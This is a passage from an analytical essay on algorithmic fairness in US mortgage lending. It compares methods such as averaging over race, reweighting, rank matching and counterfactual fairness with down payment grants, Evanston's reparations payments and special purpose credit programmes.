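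Tenev studied approvals and left models of default for later work. The case for averaging over race is weaker when the model predicts defaults. Suppose 6% of Black borrowers and 4% of white borrowers with the same credit file default, and the difference comes from how much help their families can give them. If 10% of borrowers are Black and the rest are white, averaging predicts 4.2% for everyone. This removes a real difference in risk rather than a loan officer's prejudice. Elzayn and colleagues found that a model without race already underestimated Black borrowers' risk, and averaging could increase that error.

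### Gillis's case against policing inputs

Gillis argues that regulators should test a model's results instead of judging it by its list of inputs. She built a hypothetical lender using the Boston Fed's mortgage applications, each with more than 40 variables. The data don't include defaults, so she simulated them by modelling which applications lenders had rejected and scaling the results to match public default statistics. She then trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, on 2,000 applicants and applied it to 2,000 others.

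The model did not use race, but it still predicted higher risk for minority applicants. Gillis then also removed the ten variables most closely correlated with race. The gap between the groups' median predictions narrowed but didn't close, and it narrowed partly because the model had less information to tell any applicants apart.

She also used a model to predict two other traits that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act protects from the remaining variables: whether an applicant was older or younger than the area's median age, and whether the applicant was married. Given one applicant from each category, the model would rank the two correctly 84% of the time for age and 90% for marital status.

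These results show that a lender can't prove a model is neutral by listing the inputs it leaves out. They don't establish that the model was using race indirectly, because minority applicants' incomes and debts could produce a gap in predicted risk even if the model learned nothing else about them. Gillis also derived the simulated defaults from past rejections, so her simulation can't show how much of the gap reflects real differences in repayment.

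Leaving out race can also widen the gap in predicted risk between groups. In Gillis's simulation of her example, a lender that used education as a proxy for ability overestimated the risk of minority borrowers. When the model included race, it could weight the lack of a degree differently for each group, and their predicted risks became more alike. Averaging over race could not do this, because it gives the same prediction to any two applicants with the same file. The lender would have to use race in the prediction itself, which raises the problem of disparate treatment.

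Other researchers still want controls on inputs. Prince and Schwarcz (2020), in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, suggest several, including requiring models that isolate the predictive power of permitted variables. They also discuss limiting companies to variables a regulator has approved in advance. Bartlett and colleagues propose an "input accountability test", which divides each input into a part that predicts creditworthiness and a part that doesn't. If the second part is correlated with a protected trait, the lender can't use the input.

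Gillis doubts that even ordinary inputs such as income would pass that test. If they failed, lenders might have to charge everyone the same price. She also warns that a list of approved variables could shut out people with little credit history. In 2010, 11% of US adults had no credit record and another 8.3% had records too thin or out of date to score. Some of them could qualify if lenders considered newer kinds of data, such as rent payments.

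These objections are weaker against averaging over race. The lender doesn't have to identify every proxy or decide whether each input causes default, and it can keep inputs that help people with little credit history. But Tenev's redlining test supports one of Gillis's points, that the lender still has to know which variables the bias worked through.

Under Gillis's alternative, the lender would choose its inputs and algorithm, and a regulator would test the finished model on hypothetical borrowers. The regulator could keep these borrowers' details secret so that the lender couldn't tailor the model to them. The regulator would then check whether similar borrowers get similar prices, and whether the model widens or narrows the gaps left by an older method. Because the model exists before anyone applies, the regulator could run the test before the lender made any loans.

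In 2019 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau reported that a model from Upstart, an online lender, approved 27% more applicants than a traditional model and led to 16% lower average interest rates on approved loans. Those figures show wider access to credit, but not whether the gaps between racial groups narrowed.

Tenev's first experiment shows how an outcome test could miss bias. The model without ethnicity denied 17.3% of Hispanic applicants, while the altered decisions had denied 19.3%. A regulator that used the altered decisions as its baseline would see an improvement, even though the original decisions had denied only 9.5%. Gillis recognises that current practice can be a weak standard and suggests raising the baseline over time.

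Comparing similar borrowers could also fail to reveal discrimination. The model without ethnicity treated any two applicants with the same inputs identically, so a regulator that compared only such pairs would find none. To detect the bias, the regulator would have to leave some inputs, such as county, out of its definition of "similar". Gillis accepts that this definition is a moral choice and that it could include figures, such as credit scores, that themselves reflect disadvantage.

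A regulator also has to decide which results to compare. In the neighbourhood test by Agarwal and colleagues, Mistral-7B had almost no gap in denials, so it would do well on a test of approvals. But when it denied both versions of an application, it usually gave more reasons for the minority-area version. The difference was statistically significant in 12 of the 15 combinations of state and group. An applicant with a longer list of reasons may have more to fix before reapplying.

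## Adjusting the inputs themselves

Averaging over race and county does not change the figures in an applicant's file. A lender can instead change those figures, either by correcting an error or by replacing an accurate figure with an estimate of what it would have been without past discrimination.

### Correcting an appraisal

Suppose a buyer borrows $270,000 for a house worth $300,000, a loan-to-value ratio of 90%. If the appraiser values the house at $285,000, the lender calculates a ratio of 94.7%. But if the buyer defaults, the lender would be selling a $300,000 house, so the higher ratio overstates the lender's risk.

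The hard part is finding out that the appraisal is $15,000 too low. The lender could check it against an automated valuation, and Teikari and colleagues report that the best automated models have a median error below 5% in places with plenty of recent sales. The error in this example is also 5%, so the lender would catch an appraisal of $240,000 but often couldn't tell whether $285,000 or $300,000 was right. The models are less accurate for unusual houses and in places where few homes sell.

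Better records might help. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac are making appraisers switch to a new data format by 2026. Appraisers have to choose a defined condition rating from C1 to C6 and a defined quality rating from Q1 to Q6, and can no longer write descriptions like "average plus". Software can then compare appraisals and flag a floor area that doesn't match earlier records. I expect less from the ratings themselves, because appraisers were already using the C1 to C6 scale in the study where two of them agreed on a house's condition rating only 32% of the time.

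More accurate appraisals would also hurt some buyers. Teikari and colleagues mention that borrowers default somewhat more often when the appraisal exactly equals the contract price, which suggests that some appraisers confirm prices that an independent valuation would not support. An accurate appraisal would raise those buyers' loan-to-value ratios. There seems to be no good estimate of how many more applicants would get a loan if appraisals were accurate. The number is probably modest, since lenders gave collateral as the main reason for only about 10% of denials, and low appraisals account for only some of those.

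### Rent and bank records for thin credit files

A renter who has paid $1,500 a month on time for ten years may have no record of it in a credit file. Fannie Mae's software began looking for rent payments in September 2021. According to Fannie Mae's *FAQs*, last updated in January 2025, the software searches the credit report, or 12 months of bank transactions, for payments of at least $300 a month that match the rent on the application. At least one borrower must have rented for a year and have either no mortgage on the credit report, a limited credit history or no credit score.

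Missed rent payments don't count against anyone, because the software can't distinguish a missed payment from one made in cash. The rent record can help a renter get approved, but it doesn't change their credit score, so it won't lower an upfront fee that depends on the score.

The evidence that rent payments predict mortgage default is partly indirect. In 2018, Goodman and Zhu of the Urban Institute reasoned from people who already had mortgages. They argued that past rent payments should be predictive because past mortgage payments predict later ones, and renters and owners with similar incomes mostly spend similar amounts on housing. According to DS News, they found that borrowers with credit scores below 700 and loan-to-value ratios of 80 to 95% had a 1.14% chance of becoming seriously delinquent if they had missed no payments for two years. But a lender had already approved all of these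 borrowers for mortgages, which isn't true of renters in general.

VantageScore studied more than 600,000 renters and found that adding on-time rent payments improved its score's predictive performance by 11%, according to National Mortgage Professional's *Millions More Would Be Mortgage-Ready If Their Rental Payments Were Reported*.

Bank records can also show whether a household regularly has money left over. Schwartz and Threadgill found that borrowers with exceptional results on Fannie Mae's cash-flow assessment performed materially better than borrowers without an assessment. They compared home-purchase loans from similar periods but don't mention controlling for credit scores, so some of the difference may come from information the software already used.

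The effect on approvals has been small so far. In 2021, Fannie Mae estimated that 17% of a sample of applicants could have received its best recommendation if the software had considered their rent, the trade magazine Builder reported. In most of the first year after the change, just over 2,000 applications became eligible because of it. About 41% of those borrowers were Black or Hispanic, according to Fannie Mae's *Making Rent Count*.

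Missing data probably explain much of the shortfall. Schwartz and Threadgill found enough rent information in the bank records of only about 2% of recent applicants with little or no credit history. The software now also counts rent on credit reports, which would have raised that share to 4.1%. About 7% of all applications had enough bank data for a cash-flow assessment.

The FHA also counts rent in borrowers' favor, by loosening its software's threshold for first-time buyers who have paid at least $300 a month on time for a year. But HUD, the department that runs the FHA, limits this to buyers with a credit score of at least 620, which excludes people with no score.

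If more landlords reported rent to the credit bureaus, more renters would have a credit record. Hollier (2023), in *Fannie Extends Positive Rent Payment Reporting Pilot*, reported that over 240,000 renters had taken part in the Fannie Mae pilot and that 58% of them saw their FICO scores rise. An Urban Institute study found that reporting increased the share of tenants with a VantageScore by 12 percentage points and made tenants more likely to reach 601, the start of "near-prime". *Rent reporting emerges as a must have amenity for credit conscious renters* (GlobeSt, 2025) adds that the study found no statistically significant effect on reaching 661, the start of "prime", although the sample was too small to detect a moderate one. In VantageScore's own study, people who previously had no score averaged 654.

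Rent data therefore seem to give many people who had no score a middling one. Blattner and Nelson estimated that equally precise scores would close up to half the gap in approval rates, but a year of rent payments supplies only some of the information missing from thin files.

### Adding back a loss

Now take a buyer of a $300,000 house who has $30,000 to put down. The figure is correct. Suppose researchers conclude that past exclusion cost this buyer another $15,000 of savings. The simplest adjustment removes the estimated effect:

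adjusted figure = actual figure − estimated effect of discrimination

The effect here is −$15,000, so the adjusted down payment is $45,000 and the adjusted loan-to-value ratio is 85%.

Researchers can rarely estimate how much past discrimination affected one family. If they use an average for all Black applicants, a buyer whose grandparents lost a house gets the same $15,000 adjustment as one who arrived from Ghana ten years ago. A flat amount also doesn't vary with an applicant's savings, so someone with no savings could get as much as someone with $200,000.

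### Matching ranks across groups

Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014), in *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, proposed a method that uses ranks instead of a flat amount:

1. Find the applicant's rank within their own group.
2. Look up the figure at that rank in each group.
3. Replace the applicant's figure with the median of those figures, which for two groups is the midpoint.

Suppose the median Black buyer has $30,000 to put down and the median white buyer has $60,000. The adjustment changes both figures to $45,000. If each is buying a $300,000 house, the Black buyer's loan-to-value ratio falls from 90% to 85%, and the white buyer's rises from 80% to 85%. The adjusted down payments have the same distribution in both groups, so this input alone no longer helps predict race. Within each group, buyers who saved more still rank higher.

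A lender can also go only part of the way, by choosing a number λ between 0 and 1:

new figure = (1 − λ) × actual figure + λ × fully adjusted figure

With λ at 0.5, our buyer's down payment becomes $37,500. Feldman and colleagues offer this as a way to balance fairness against accuracy. A lender might instead set λ to the share of the gap that it attributes to past discrimination, but the method can't estimate that share. With λ at 1, the method removes the whole gap, whether the cause was redlining, lower wages or a difference in age.

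The method needs inputs with a natural order. Feldman and colleagues dropped unordered categories before testing it, and a mortgage model would have to do something similar with county. They also adjust each input separately, so a combination of inputs could still reveal race. For example, if savings rise with income in only one group, matching the ranks of each input won't remove that difference. Their tests used firefighters' exam results, German credit records and US income data.

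### Reweighting past decisions

Reweighting leaves every applicant's figures as they are and changes how much each old application counts in training. Toon Calders, Faisal Kamiran and Mykola Pechenizkiy proposed a version in 2009, and Kamiran and Calders developed it further. *The more the merrier* (2025), which applies the method to credit scoring, gives the weight for an application from group A with outcome Y as:

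(share of applications from A × share with outcome Y) / (share from A that have outcome Y)

All three shares are out of the whole dataset. Suppose lenders approved 100 of 200 Black applicants and 560 of 800 white applicants, so that the overall approval rate was 66%:

| | Approved | Denied |
|---|---|---|
| Black applicants | 100 people, weight 1.32 | 100 people, weight 0.68 |
| White applicants | 560 people, weight 0.94 | 240 people, weight 1.13 |

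After weighting, the Black approvals count as 132 out of 200 and the white approvals as 528 out of 800, or 66% for each group. A model trained on the weighted data is less likely to associate race, or a proxy for race, with denial.

The smaller group's weights are further from 1, so a few unusual Black applicants can strongly influence the model. *Reweighting is not Harmless* (2026) studies how a group's size and the frequency of the outcome within it determine which group the method makes worse off. It also cites earlier work in which reweighting reduced bias in a decision tree but not in a model that compares each applicant with the most similar past cases.

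Reweighting makes sense if the training labels are the decisions of prejudiced loan officers. If the label is default, the same formula gives more weight to Black borrowers who repaid and less to those who didn't, so the model learns a default rate for Black borrowers that is lower than the real one. Our buyer's application still shows a $30,000 down payment and a 90% ratio, but the model now scores people with files like that differently.

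### Counterfactual fairness and its causal graph

In *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017), Kusner, Loftus and colleagues call a decision fair to a person if it would be the same in a hypothetical world where that person belonged to a different demographic group. They demonstrate the idea by predicting success in law school.

To work out what a person's figures would be in that world, we need a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows show what affects what. A very simple one for a mortgage might be:

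race → family wealth → down payment → loan-to-value ratio → default

The down payment also depends on things about the buyer that race didn't affect, which we can call U. Suppose the graph comes with this equation, where B is 1 for a Black buyer and 0 for a white one:

down payment = $45,000 − ($15,000 × B) + U

The calculation then has three steps:

1. Work out U from the actual figures. Our buyer is Black and has $30,000, so U is zero.
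2. Change B to 0 and keep U the same.
3. Recalculate everything further along the arrows. The down payment becomes $45,000 and the ratio 85%.

A Black buyer with a $40,000 down payment has a U of $10,000, so the recalculated down payment would be $55,000. With an equation this simple, the method adds $15,000 to every Black buyer's down payment. A graph is more useful when one effect leads to several others. For example, less family wealth may also mean more student debt, and the recalculation would then change the debt-to-income ratio too. Lenders could decide that some arrows are fair and leave them in place.

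It isn't obvious what it means to change a person's race and keep everything else about them the same. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) argues that we first have to choose which hypothetical worlds to consider and how to judge which are closest to ours. A buyer born white might have had different parents and grown up in a different city. For redlining, the more relevant hypothetical keeps the family and its race the same and changes the FHA's policy. Changing only the policy would probably restore much less wealth than changing the buyer's race, because wages, inheritance and many other things also connect race to wealth. A graph that has only an arrow from race to wealth can't separate the policy's effect from the others.

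Lending data can't show which causal graph is right either. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (2022) argues that counterfactual fairness amounts to demographic parity, which in lending means equal approval rates across groups. Silva, who co-wrote the original paper on counterfactual fairness, disagrees in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024). Silva points out that different causal models can fit the same data but imply different conclusions about which predictions are fair. A lending model with equal approval rates could therefore be counterfactually fair under one graph but not under another.

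I think Silva is right about the definition, but the argument is awkward for a lender because two analysts with the same applications could defend different adjusted down payments, and the data wouldn't show who was right. *Decomposing Discrimination* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about credit decisions. Neighbourhood disinvestment, discrimination by employers and inherited wealth affect both applicants' finances and the outcome, but researchers usually can't measure them. Observational data alone therefore can't identify how much of the effect of race passes through the financial inputs.

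### Tests on mortgage data

*Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* tested two methods that combine a causal graph with ranks. The data were 83,808 applications from Wisconsin in 2022, about 5% from Black applicants and the rest from white applicants. Lenders approved 48.6% of the Black applicants and 67.9% of the white applicants.

Both methods, fairadapt and warping, replace each Black applicant's figures with those at the same rank among white applicants and leave white applicants' figures unchanged. If the median white buyer has $60,000, our buyer's adjusted down payment would be $60,000 instead of the $45,000 from Feldman and colleagues' midpoint, and the ratio would be 80%. Fairadapt estimates the whole distribution of each input, while warping estimates a typical value for each applicant and ranks people by how far they are from it.

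| Data for training and testing | Gap in predicted approvals | Chance of ranking an approved application above a denied one |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 19.1 points | 71.6% |
| Adjusted with fairadapt | 1.1 points | 71.2% |
| Adjusted with warping | 0.6 points | 71.3% |

The gap almost disappears, and the model seems to lose hardly any accuracy. But the methods changed the lenders' decisions as well as the inputs, because race affects approval in the graph. The accuracy figures for the adjusted data therefore measure how well a model predicts the changed decisions, not how well it predicts the real ones, let alone who would repay. We'd also expect a small gap once the methods have removed the effect of race from both the inputs and the decisions.

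The test also used only a few variables: the loan's amount and purpose, the debt ratio, and the applicant's age, gender and race. It left out credit scores and loan-to-value ratios. The researchers assumed that every effect of race on approval was unjust, and they warn that the methods work less well if the causal graph is wrong.

*Fighting discrimination in mortgage lending* (Zewe, 2022) describes DualFair, which edits the training data more drastically. It divides applicants into groups by race, ethnicity and sex, then copies records in small groups and deletes records from large ones until the groups are equal in size. It also evens out the share of approvals in each group. Finally, it changes each applicant's race, ethnicity and sex one at a time and removes the applicant if the predicted decision changes. The researchers tested it on 2019 HMDA data from six states, again with approval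 as the label. On their own measure, which considers all three traits together, predictions became fairer in four of the six states, and accuracy stayed high.

In *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Samad, Akinwumi and colleagues (2025) say the main advantage of methods that adjust the data is that they work with any model. They also warn that the changes to the data can be significant and that relabelling past outcomes can be subjective.

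The closest test with repayment data adjusts a model's scores instead of its inputs. Merrill, Jones and colleagues, in *Improving Mortgage Underwriting and Pricing Outcomes for Protected Classes through Distribution Matching*, trained models to predict which borrowers would fall 60 days behind within four years. They used about 3.2 million loans made from 2010 to 2016. During training they penalised differences between groups' score distributions, which made the groups' predicted risks more similar, much as aligning every input would.

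The team then treated the riskiest sixth of borrowers as denials. The ratio of the Black approval rate to the white rate rose, in some cases by 13% or more, at what the team describes as the same accuracy. These preliminary results come from the National Fair Housing Alliance and a company that works on algorithmic fairness. The data included no rejected applicants, and 59% of the records lacked a debt-to-income ratio. When choosing the best models, the team rounded accuracy to the nearest five percentage points, which could hide a small loss.

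Their measure of accuracy, like the one in Tenev's tests, could also miss large errors for a small group. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025), an audit of a financial technology company, supports Elzayn and colleagues' finding that models without race underestimate Black borrowers' risk. Adding race and gender to the risk model made its predictions match actual default rates for every group, but would lower the approval rate for Black borrowers by 3 percentage points.

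### If the borrower can't repay

Our buyer's adjusted ratio of 85% is the ratio for a $255,000 loan, but the actual loan is still $270,000. Suppose the buyer loses their job the next year, before paying off much of the debt, and the house sells for $240,000. The sale leaves a shortfall of $30,000 before selling costs, twice the $15,000 that the adjusted ratio implies.

The buyer has also lost the $30,000 down payment, and in some states may still owe the lender the shortfall. Tenev argues more generally that giving people in a disadvantaged group loans they can't repay may not make the group better off. Some families could end up poorer because of an adjustment meant to make up for lost wealth.

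One argument for adjusting down payments is that they indicate how well someone manages money, as well as providing a cushion against falling prices. Someone who saved $30,000 without help may be more careful than someone whose parents gave them the money, so adjusting the figure could make it a better sign of careful saving, though a worse measure of the cushion. This is plausible for individuals, but it is unlikely to be the main effect, because models without race already underestimate Black borrowers' risk on average. A lender would do better to look for direct evidence of careful saving, such as bank records.

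Past defaults may also have depended on the loan terms people were given. If a lender charged Black borrowers more and some of them fell behind because of it, a model trained on those defaults would attribute them to the borrowers. Majumdar, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *A Causal Framework to Measure and Mitigate Non-binary Treatment Discrimination*, propose separating the borrower's characteristics from the terms the lender sets, such as the size and length of the loan. Their risk score averages a person's predicted likelihood of default over the range of terms that the better-treated group received.

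They tested this on differences between men and women. Using HMDA data from 2017, they estimated that women in New York would have had loans about $29,000 larger if lenders had treated them as men, but only about $7,000 of that was a direct effect of gender. The rest came through other characteristics, such as income. To study repayment, they used a separate German loan dataset. They estimated that men would have had slightly smaller and shorter loans if lenders had treated them as women. About 8% of the men who defaulted would then have repaid, and about 1% of those who repaid would have defaulted. All these estimates assume that the data include every important factor that affects both the terms and the outcome.

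Loan terms can therefore matter, although this is weak evidence about race and US mortgages. For our buyer, cutting the interest rate on a 30-year loan of $270,000 from 6.5% to 6% lowers the monthly payment by about $88, which makes a missed payment a little less likely. But it barely reduces the $30,000 shortfall if the buyer has to sell in the first year.

The losses may also be small enough to be worth bearing. If five of 100 buyers like ours defaulted and had to sell for $240,000 each, the lender would lose $150,000, compared with the $75,000 it would have expected from the adjusted ratios. The extra $75,000 comes to $750 per loan, and the other 95 families would keep their homes. Many people would accept that trade. But house prices tend to fall for many borrowers at once, often when jobs are scarce too. If 20 of the 100 defaulted, the extra loss would be $300,000, and a lender that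 had relied on the adjusted ratios would not have set that money aside.

In *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions*, Fang, Chen and Ansell (2026) measured what a different kind of fairness rule would cost a lender. Using mortgage data, they found that women rejected by a model would have to improve their finances more than rejected men to get approved. They then trained models to reduce that difference. One version cut it by more than half with little change in expected losses. Another, which accounted for how a change in one input affects others, cut it by more than 90% but increased losses. The lender's risk-adjusted return fell in both cases but stayed positive.

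This suggests that a lender can afford some fairness rules, but not necessarily any particular change to its inputs. Fang and colleagues also cite research by Fu and others showing that a rule requiring equal outcomes can leave everyone worse off, including the group it is meant to protect, because it gives lenders less reason to invest in accurate models.

A lender could avoid fooling itself by keeping both ratios, using the adjusted one to decide whether to approve the loan and the actual one to decide how much money to hold against losses. It should also show the buyer the actual ratio. But the lender would then be knowingly accepting a 90% loan under a rule meant for 85% loans. That is much the same as a looser cutoff for some applicants, and it would be clearer to call it that.

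None of this is necessary if someone gives the buyer the missing $15,000. The loan is then $255,000, the actual ratio is 85%, and a sale at $240,000 leaves a shortfall of $15,000.

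## Grants and special credit programmes in place of adjusted figures

A grant towards the down payment lets the lender use the true ratio. *An Innovative Approach to Expanding Homeownership in Underserved Communities* (Neal, Mehrotra and Berry, 2026) reports that nearly half of first-time buyers have family help with the down payment. A grant gives the same help to buyers whose families cannot afford to provide it.

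Grants cost much more than adjusted figures. Giving 100 buyers $15,000 each costs $1.5 million. A lender that used adjusted ratios for the same buyers would lose only $75,000 more than it expected if five of them defaulted and sold at a loss. If the only aim is to get more families approved, it would be cheaper for a government or charity to cover the lender's extra losses. But the families own the $1.5 million as home equity, while a guarantee to the lender would help them buy without giving back any of the wealth they had lost.

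### How much money would change the decision

So and colleagues estimated what it would cost to get rejected Black applicants approved. They present the work as an example of algorithmic reparation, an idea that Jenny Davis, Apryl Williams and Michael Yang proposed in 2021. Davis and her co-authors argue that algorithms could help redress the harms of an unequal society, which is a bigger aim than making one decision fair. So and colleagues apply the idea fairly modestly. Their model is meant to help a government estimate how much help people would need, not to decide who gets a loan.

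They trained a logistic regression on the 2020 HMDA data on first mortgages, adding one state's data at a time. In this kind of model, each input raises or lowers a score, and the applicant passes if the score is high enough. The model predicted whether an applicant would get a prime loan, meaning one with an interest rate less than 1.5 percentage points above a benchmark. Applicants who got a more expensive loan therefore counted as refused.

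For each Black applicant who failed, the researchers searched for the smallest cut in the loan-to-value or debt-to-income ratio that would raise the score to the pass mark. They kept income, property value and loan length fixed because a housing grant can't change those. For example, suppose a buyer wants to borrow $85,000 for a $100,000 house. If the score would pass at a loan-to-value ratio of 80%, the buyer needs a $5,000 grant.

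| | Conventional loans | FHA loans |
|---|---|---|
| Black applicants who failed in the model | 41,830 | 52,973 |
| Those whom a lower ratio would get approved | 39,028 | 45,055 |
| Down payment help needed | $891 million in total, $41,256 on average | No amount changed the result |
| Help needed with debts | $3.6 million a month in total, $205 on average | $26 million a month in total, $578 on average |

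Most people in the model seem to have needed help with either a down payment or debts, but not both. So and colleagues write that the average applicant for a conventional loan needed both $41,256 and $205 a month. But dividing each of their totals by its average gives about 21,600 people who needed down payment help and 17,600 who needed help with debts, and together these come very close to the 39,028.

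The biggest weakness is that public HMDA data have no credit scores. People with small down payments probably have lower scores, so a model without scores will attribute some refusals to the down payment that really came from weak credit. A grant wouldn't reverse those refusals. The size of the average grant suggests this happened. For our buyer with $36,000 to put down on a $300,000 house, the average grant of $41,256 would cut the loan-to-value ratio from 88% to 74%, yet Fannie Mae buys some loans at 97%. So and colleagues answer that a housing programme couldn't change anyone's credit history anyway. That is true, but it means some of the 39,028 would still not get a loan.

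The model may also fail too many people. The 41,830 it fails are about 31% of the Black applicants for conventional loans in the data, while only about 8% of applicants of all races were turned down or got a loan that wasn't prime. Black applicants fare worse than average, but other studies find a smaller gap than this nearly fourfold one.

Other limits make the estimate too low. It covers only one year and leaves out people who didn't apply because they expected a refusal. For these reasons, So and colleagues call it a minimum. They also discuss the worry that giving more people mortgages could lead to another wave of foreclosures. They count only prime loans as a success, citing research by Ding and others that attributes foreclosures more to subprime loan terms than to borrowers' own characteristics.

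Help with debts is harder to design than help with a down payment. If a programme covers part of someone's car payment for two years, the borrower owes the full payment again when the help ends. Paying off the whole debt works better. Suppose $400 of our buyer's $800 in monthly debt payments goes on a car loan with $12,000 left. A $12,000 grant that clears the loan would lower the debt-to-income ratio from 40% to about 35%. The same grant put towards the house would lower the loan-to-value ratio from 88% to 84%, but the debt-to-income ratio would only fall to 39% at an interest rate of 6.5%. Clearing the car loan would probably do more good for a buyer whose debt-to-income ratio is just above 50%, where denials jump.

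### Evanston's $25,000 payments

Evanston, just north of Chicago, was the first US city to pay Black residents for past housing discrimination. Its council approved the programme in 2021 and pledged $10 million over ten years, enough for 400 payments of $25,000. According to the Department of Justice's summary of the rules, the money is for Black people who lived in the city as adults at any time between 1919 and 1969, and for their children, grandchildren and great-grandchildren.

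These rules fit the harm more closely than an applicant's race or address would. A Black family that moved to Evanston in 1995 doesn't qualify, while a family that left in 1980 can. *Race as Evidence* (2026), a law review essay, uses Evanston to argue that a programme can treat race as evidence of what happened to people instead of as an identity. The fit is still loose, because every recipient gets the same amount, whether a lender turned the family down three times or the family never wanted to buy.

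So and colleagues used their model to check whether $25,000 would be enough to get a mortgage in Cook County, which includes Evanston. Black applicants who had failed to get a prime conventional loan there needed an average of $33,289 in down payment help, or $173 a month towards their debts. If they had put the $25,000 towards the down payment, 500 of the 1,843 applicants, or 27.1%, would have passed. For FHA loans, spending the money on two years of debt payments would have been enough for 1,513 of 2,266 applicants, or 66.7%. But that assumes a lender would approve a 30-year mortgage even though the help with debts would end after two years.

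The test also assumes that recipients would use the money to buy a house, which many are unlikely to do. Anyone who was an adult in Evanston by 1969 was about 70 or older when the programme began. *This city led the way on reparations for Black people* (Florido, 2026) describes Kimberly Holmes-Ross, who grew up in the 5th Ward, once the only part of Evanston open to Black people, and later bought a house in the 2nd Ward. Her family is using its money to turn the basement into an apartment for her son. This would not count as a success in any mortgage model, but it adds to the value of the family's home.

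At first the city paid only for housing costs. HUD reports that the committee in charge had considered cash, which would have given people more choice, but rejected it because recipients would have owed state and federal taxes. Residents kept asking for cash, and in March 2023 the council made it an option for everyone in the programme.

William Darity, an economist at Duke University, thinks a city shouldn't attempt reparations. Acharya (2023), in *Community advocates celebrate direct cash payment reparations option*, reports Darity's argument that the aim must be to eliminate the national racial wealth gap, that the federal government is mainly responsible for the gap, and that Evanston can't afford to eliminate it. The amounts support this argument, since $25,000 is about 16% of the gap between the median wealth of white and Black people in 2019.

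Whether that counts against Evanston depends on what reparations are for, which philosophers dispute (Zhang 2023, *Redress and worldmaking*). The programme is far too small if the aim is to close the gap. But if reparations are meant to pay for what one city did to its own residents, the right amount is the loss those residents suffered, which is only part of the gap. Even then, $25,000 may be too little for a family that missed fifty years of rising house prices.

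*Illinois city hands out $25K cash payments to 44 Black residents* (Nelson, 2026) reported a new round of payments in Evanston in February 2026. But the programme may not last. In May 2024, six people sued the city with the help of Judicial Watch, a conservative legal group. WBEZ (2024) reported that the plaintiffs had relatives who lived in Evanston in the same period, but could not qualify because they were not Black themselves.

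The city asked the court to dismiss the case because none of the plaintiffs had applied. A federal judge refused in March 2026, without deciding whether the programme was legal. In June the federal government asked to join the lawsuit and asked the judge to halt the payments, according to *Trump's DOJ asks judge to halt first reparations program in U.S. history* (Riddle, 2026). In mid-September it was still trying to end the programme.

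### How special purpose credit programmes work

Lenders can also help borrowers through special purpose credit programmes, which offer better terms to economically or socially disadvantaged groups. Typical terms include a smaller down payment, a lower interest rate or no mortgage insurance. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act normally forbids lenders to consider race but makes an exception for these programmes. The Fair Housing Act has no such exception, as Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *FHFA Director Pulte Terminates Mortgage-Related Special Purpose Credit Programs for GSEs* (2025) notes.

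Before regulators narrowed the exception in 2026, a commercial lender using it had to write a plan that named the group it wanted to help and set out its rules for lending to them. It also had to show that people in the group probably wouldn't get the credit, or would get it on worse terms, under its usual standards. It could show this with its own records, outside research or government data.

A bank might have found, for example, that it turned down most Black applicants in Detroit for lack of a down payment, and offered to provide one. It did not have to prove that redlining had caused their lack of savings. The exception was therefore much easier to use than any method that starts from an estimate of historical harm, but the amount of help was not tied to the size of the loss.

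Bank of America (2022) announced a programme of this kind for first-time buyers in Black and Hispanic neighbourhoods of Charlotte, Dallas, Detroit, Los Angeles and Miami. The bank provided the down payment and charged no closing costs. According to National Mortgage Professional's *Bank of America Loan Targets Black, Hispanic Homebuyers*, the bank also required no mortgage insurance and set no minimum credit score. Instead, it looked at whether applicants had paid their rent, phone, utility and car insurance bills on time. Buyers had to take a course before applying.

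This approach corrects a poorly measured input by adding bill payments to a thin credit file. Savings are measured accurately, so the bank provides money to make up for what the borrower lacks. Neither step requires the bank to put a false figure into its model.

### Choosing people or choosing places

Bank of America's programme was place-based. Buyers qualified based on their income and the home's location, so a white buyer in an eligible part of Detroit could use it and a Black buyer in a mostly white suburb couldn't. A people-based programme lends to members of the disadvantaged group wherever they buy.

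The Urban Institute's *How Place-Based Special Purpose Credit Programs Can Reduce the Racial Homeownership Gap* (2022) makes a case for both types and suggests that such programmes could do for Black communities what the New Deal did for white homeownership. The comparison is apt in one respect, because the FHA also chose neighbourhoods in which to make credit cheaper.

So and D'Ignazio (2023), in *Race-neutral vs race-conscious*, used a predictive model to compare the two approaches nationally. They found that people-based programmes that consider race would be two to three times as effective at closing the racial gap in housing wealth as the other existing types. The result is hypothetical, since no such programme has been available nationwide.

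A calculation shows why a difference of that size is plausible. Suppose a people-based programme makes 1,000 loans to Black buyers, and a place-based programme makes 1,000 loans in neighbourhoods where 40% of the buyers are Black. All 1,000 of the first programme's loans help narrow the gap, but only 400 of the second's do, and its 600 loans to other buyers may widen it. The first programme reaches 2.5 times as many Black buyers with the same number of loans.

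Another drawback of place-based lending is that it only helps families buy in certain neighbourhoods. If prices there grow more slowly than elsewhere, as they did for decades in areas that HOLC graded D, the buyers get a house but fall further behind in wealth. A people-based programme lets them buy where they expect prices to rise.

But the measure So and D'Ignazio chose partly determines the result. A loan to a poor white family does not narrow the racial wealth gap, so a programme that makes many such loans will look ineffective even if every borrower is better off. Neal and colleagues raise the opposite concern, that special purpose programmes may not serve rural areas where many white households have low incomes and little wealth. People-based programmes are also no better than place-based ones at identifying the families that redlining harmed.

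### What the lenders did next

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac supported special purpose programmes that helped with down payments and closing costs. In March 2025 their regulator ordered them to stop. It called the support "inappropriate for regulated entities in conservatorship", according to Orrick's *FHFA reportedly ends program for down payment and closing cost assistance* (2025). Both companies have been in conservatorship, a form of government control, since 2008.

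Place's *Banks ended aid to minority borrowers before official ban* (2026) reports that some banks then closed their own programmes before federal agencies withdrew their support for them in August 2026. Some lenders did not want the change. In *Agencies rescind SPCP statement* (2026), ICBA restates the community bankers' position that programmes are less effective at widening access to credit when they can't use race or sex to decide who qualifies.

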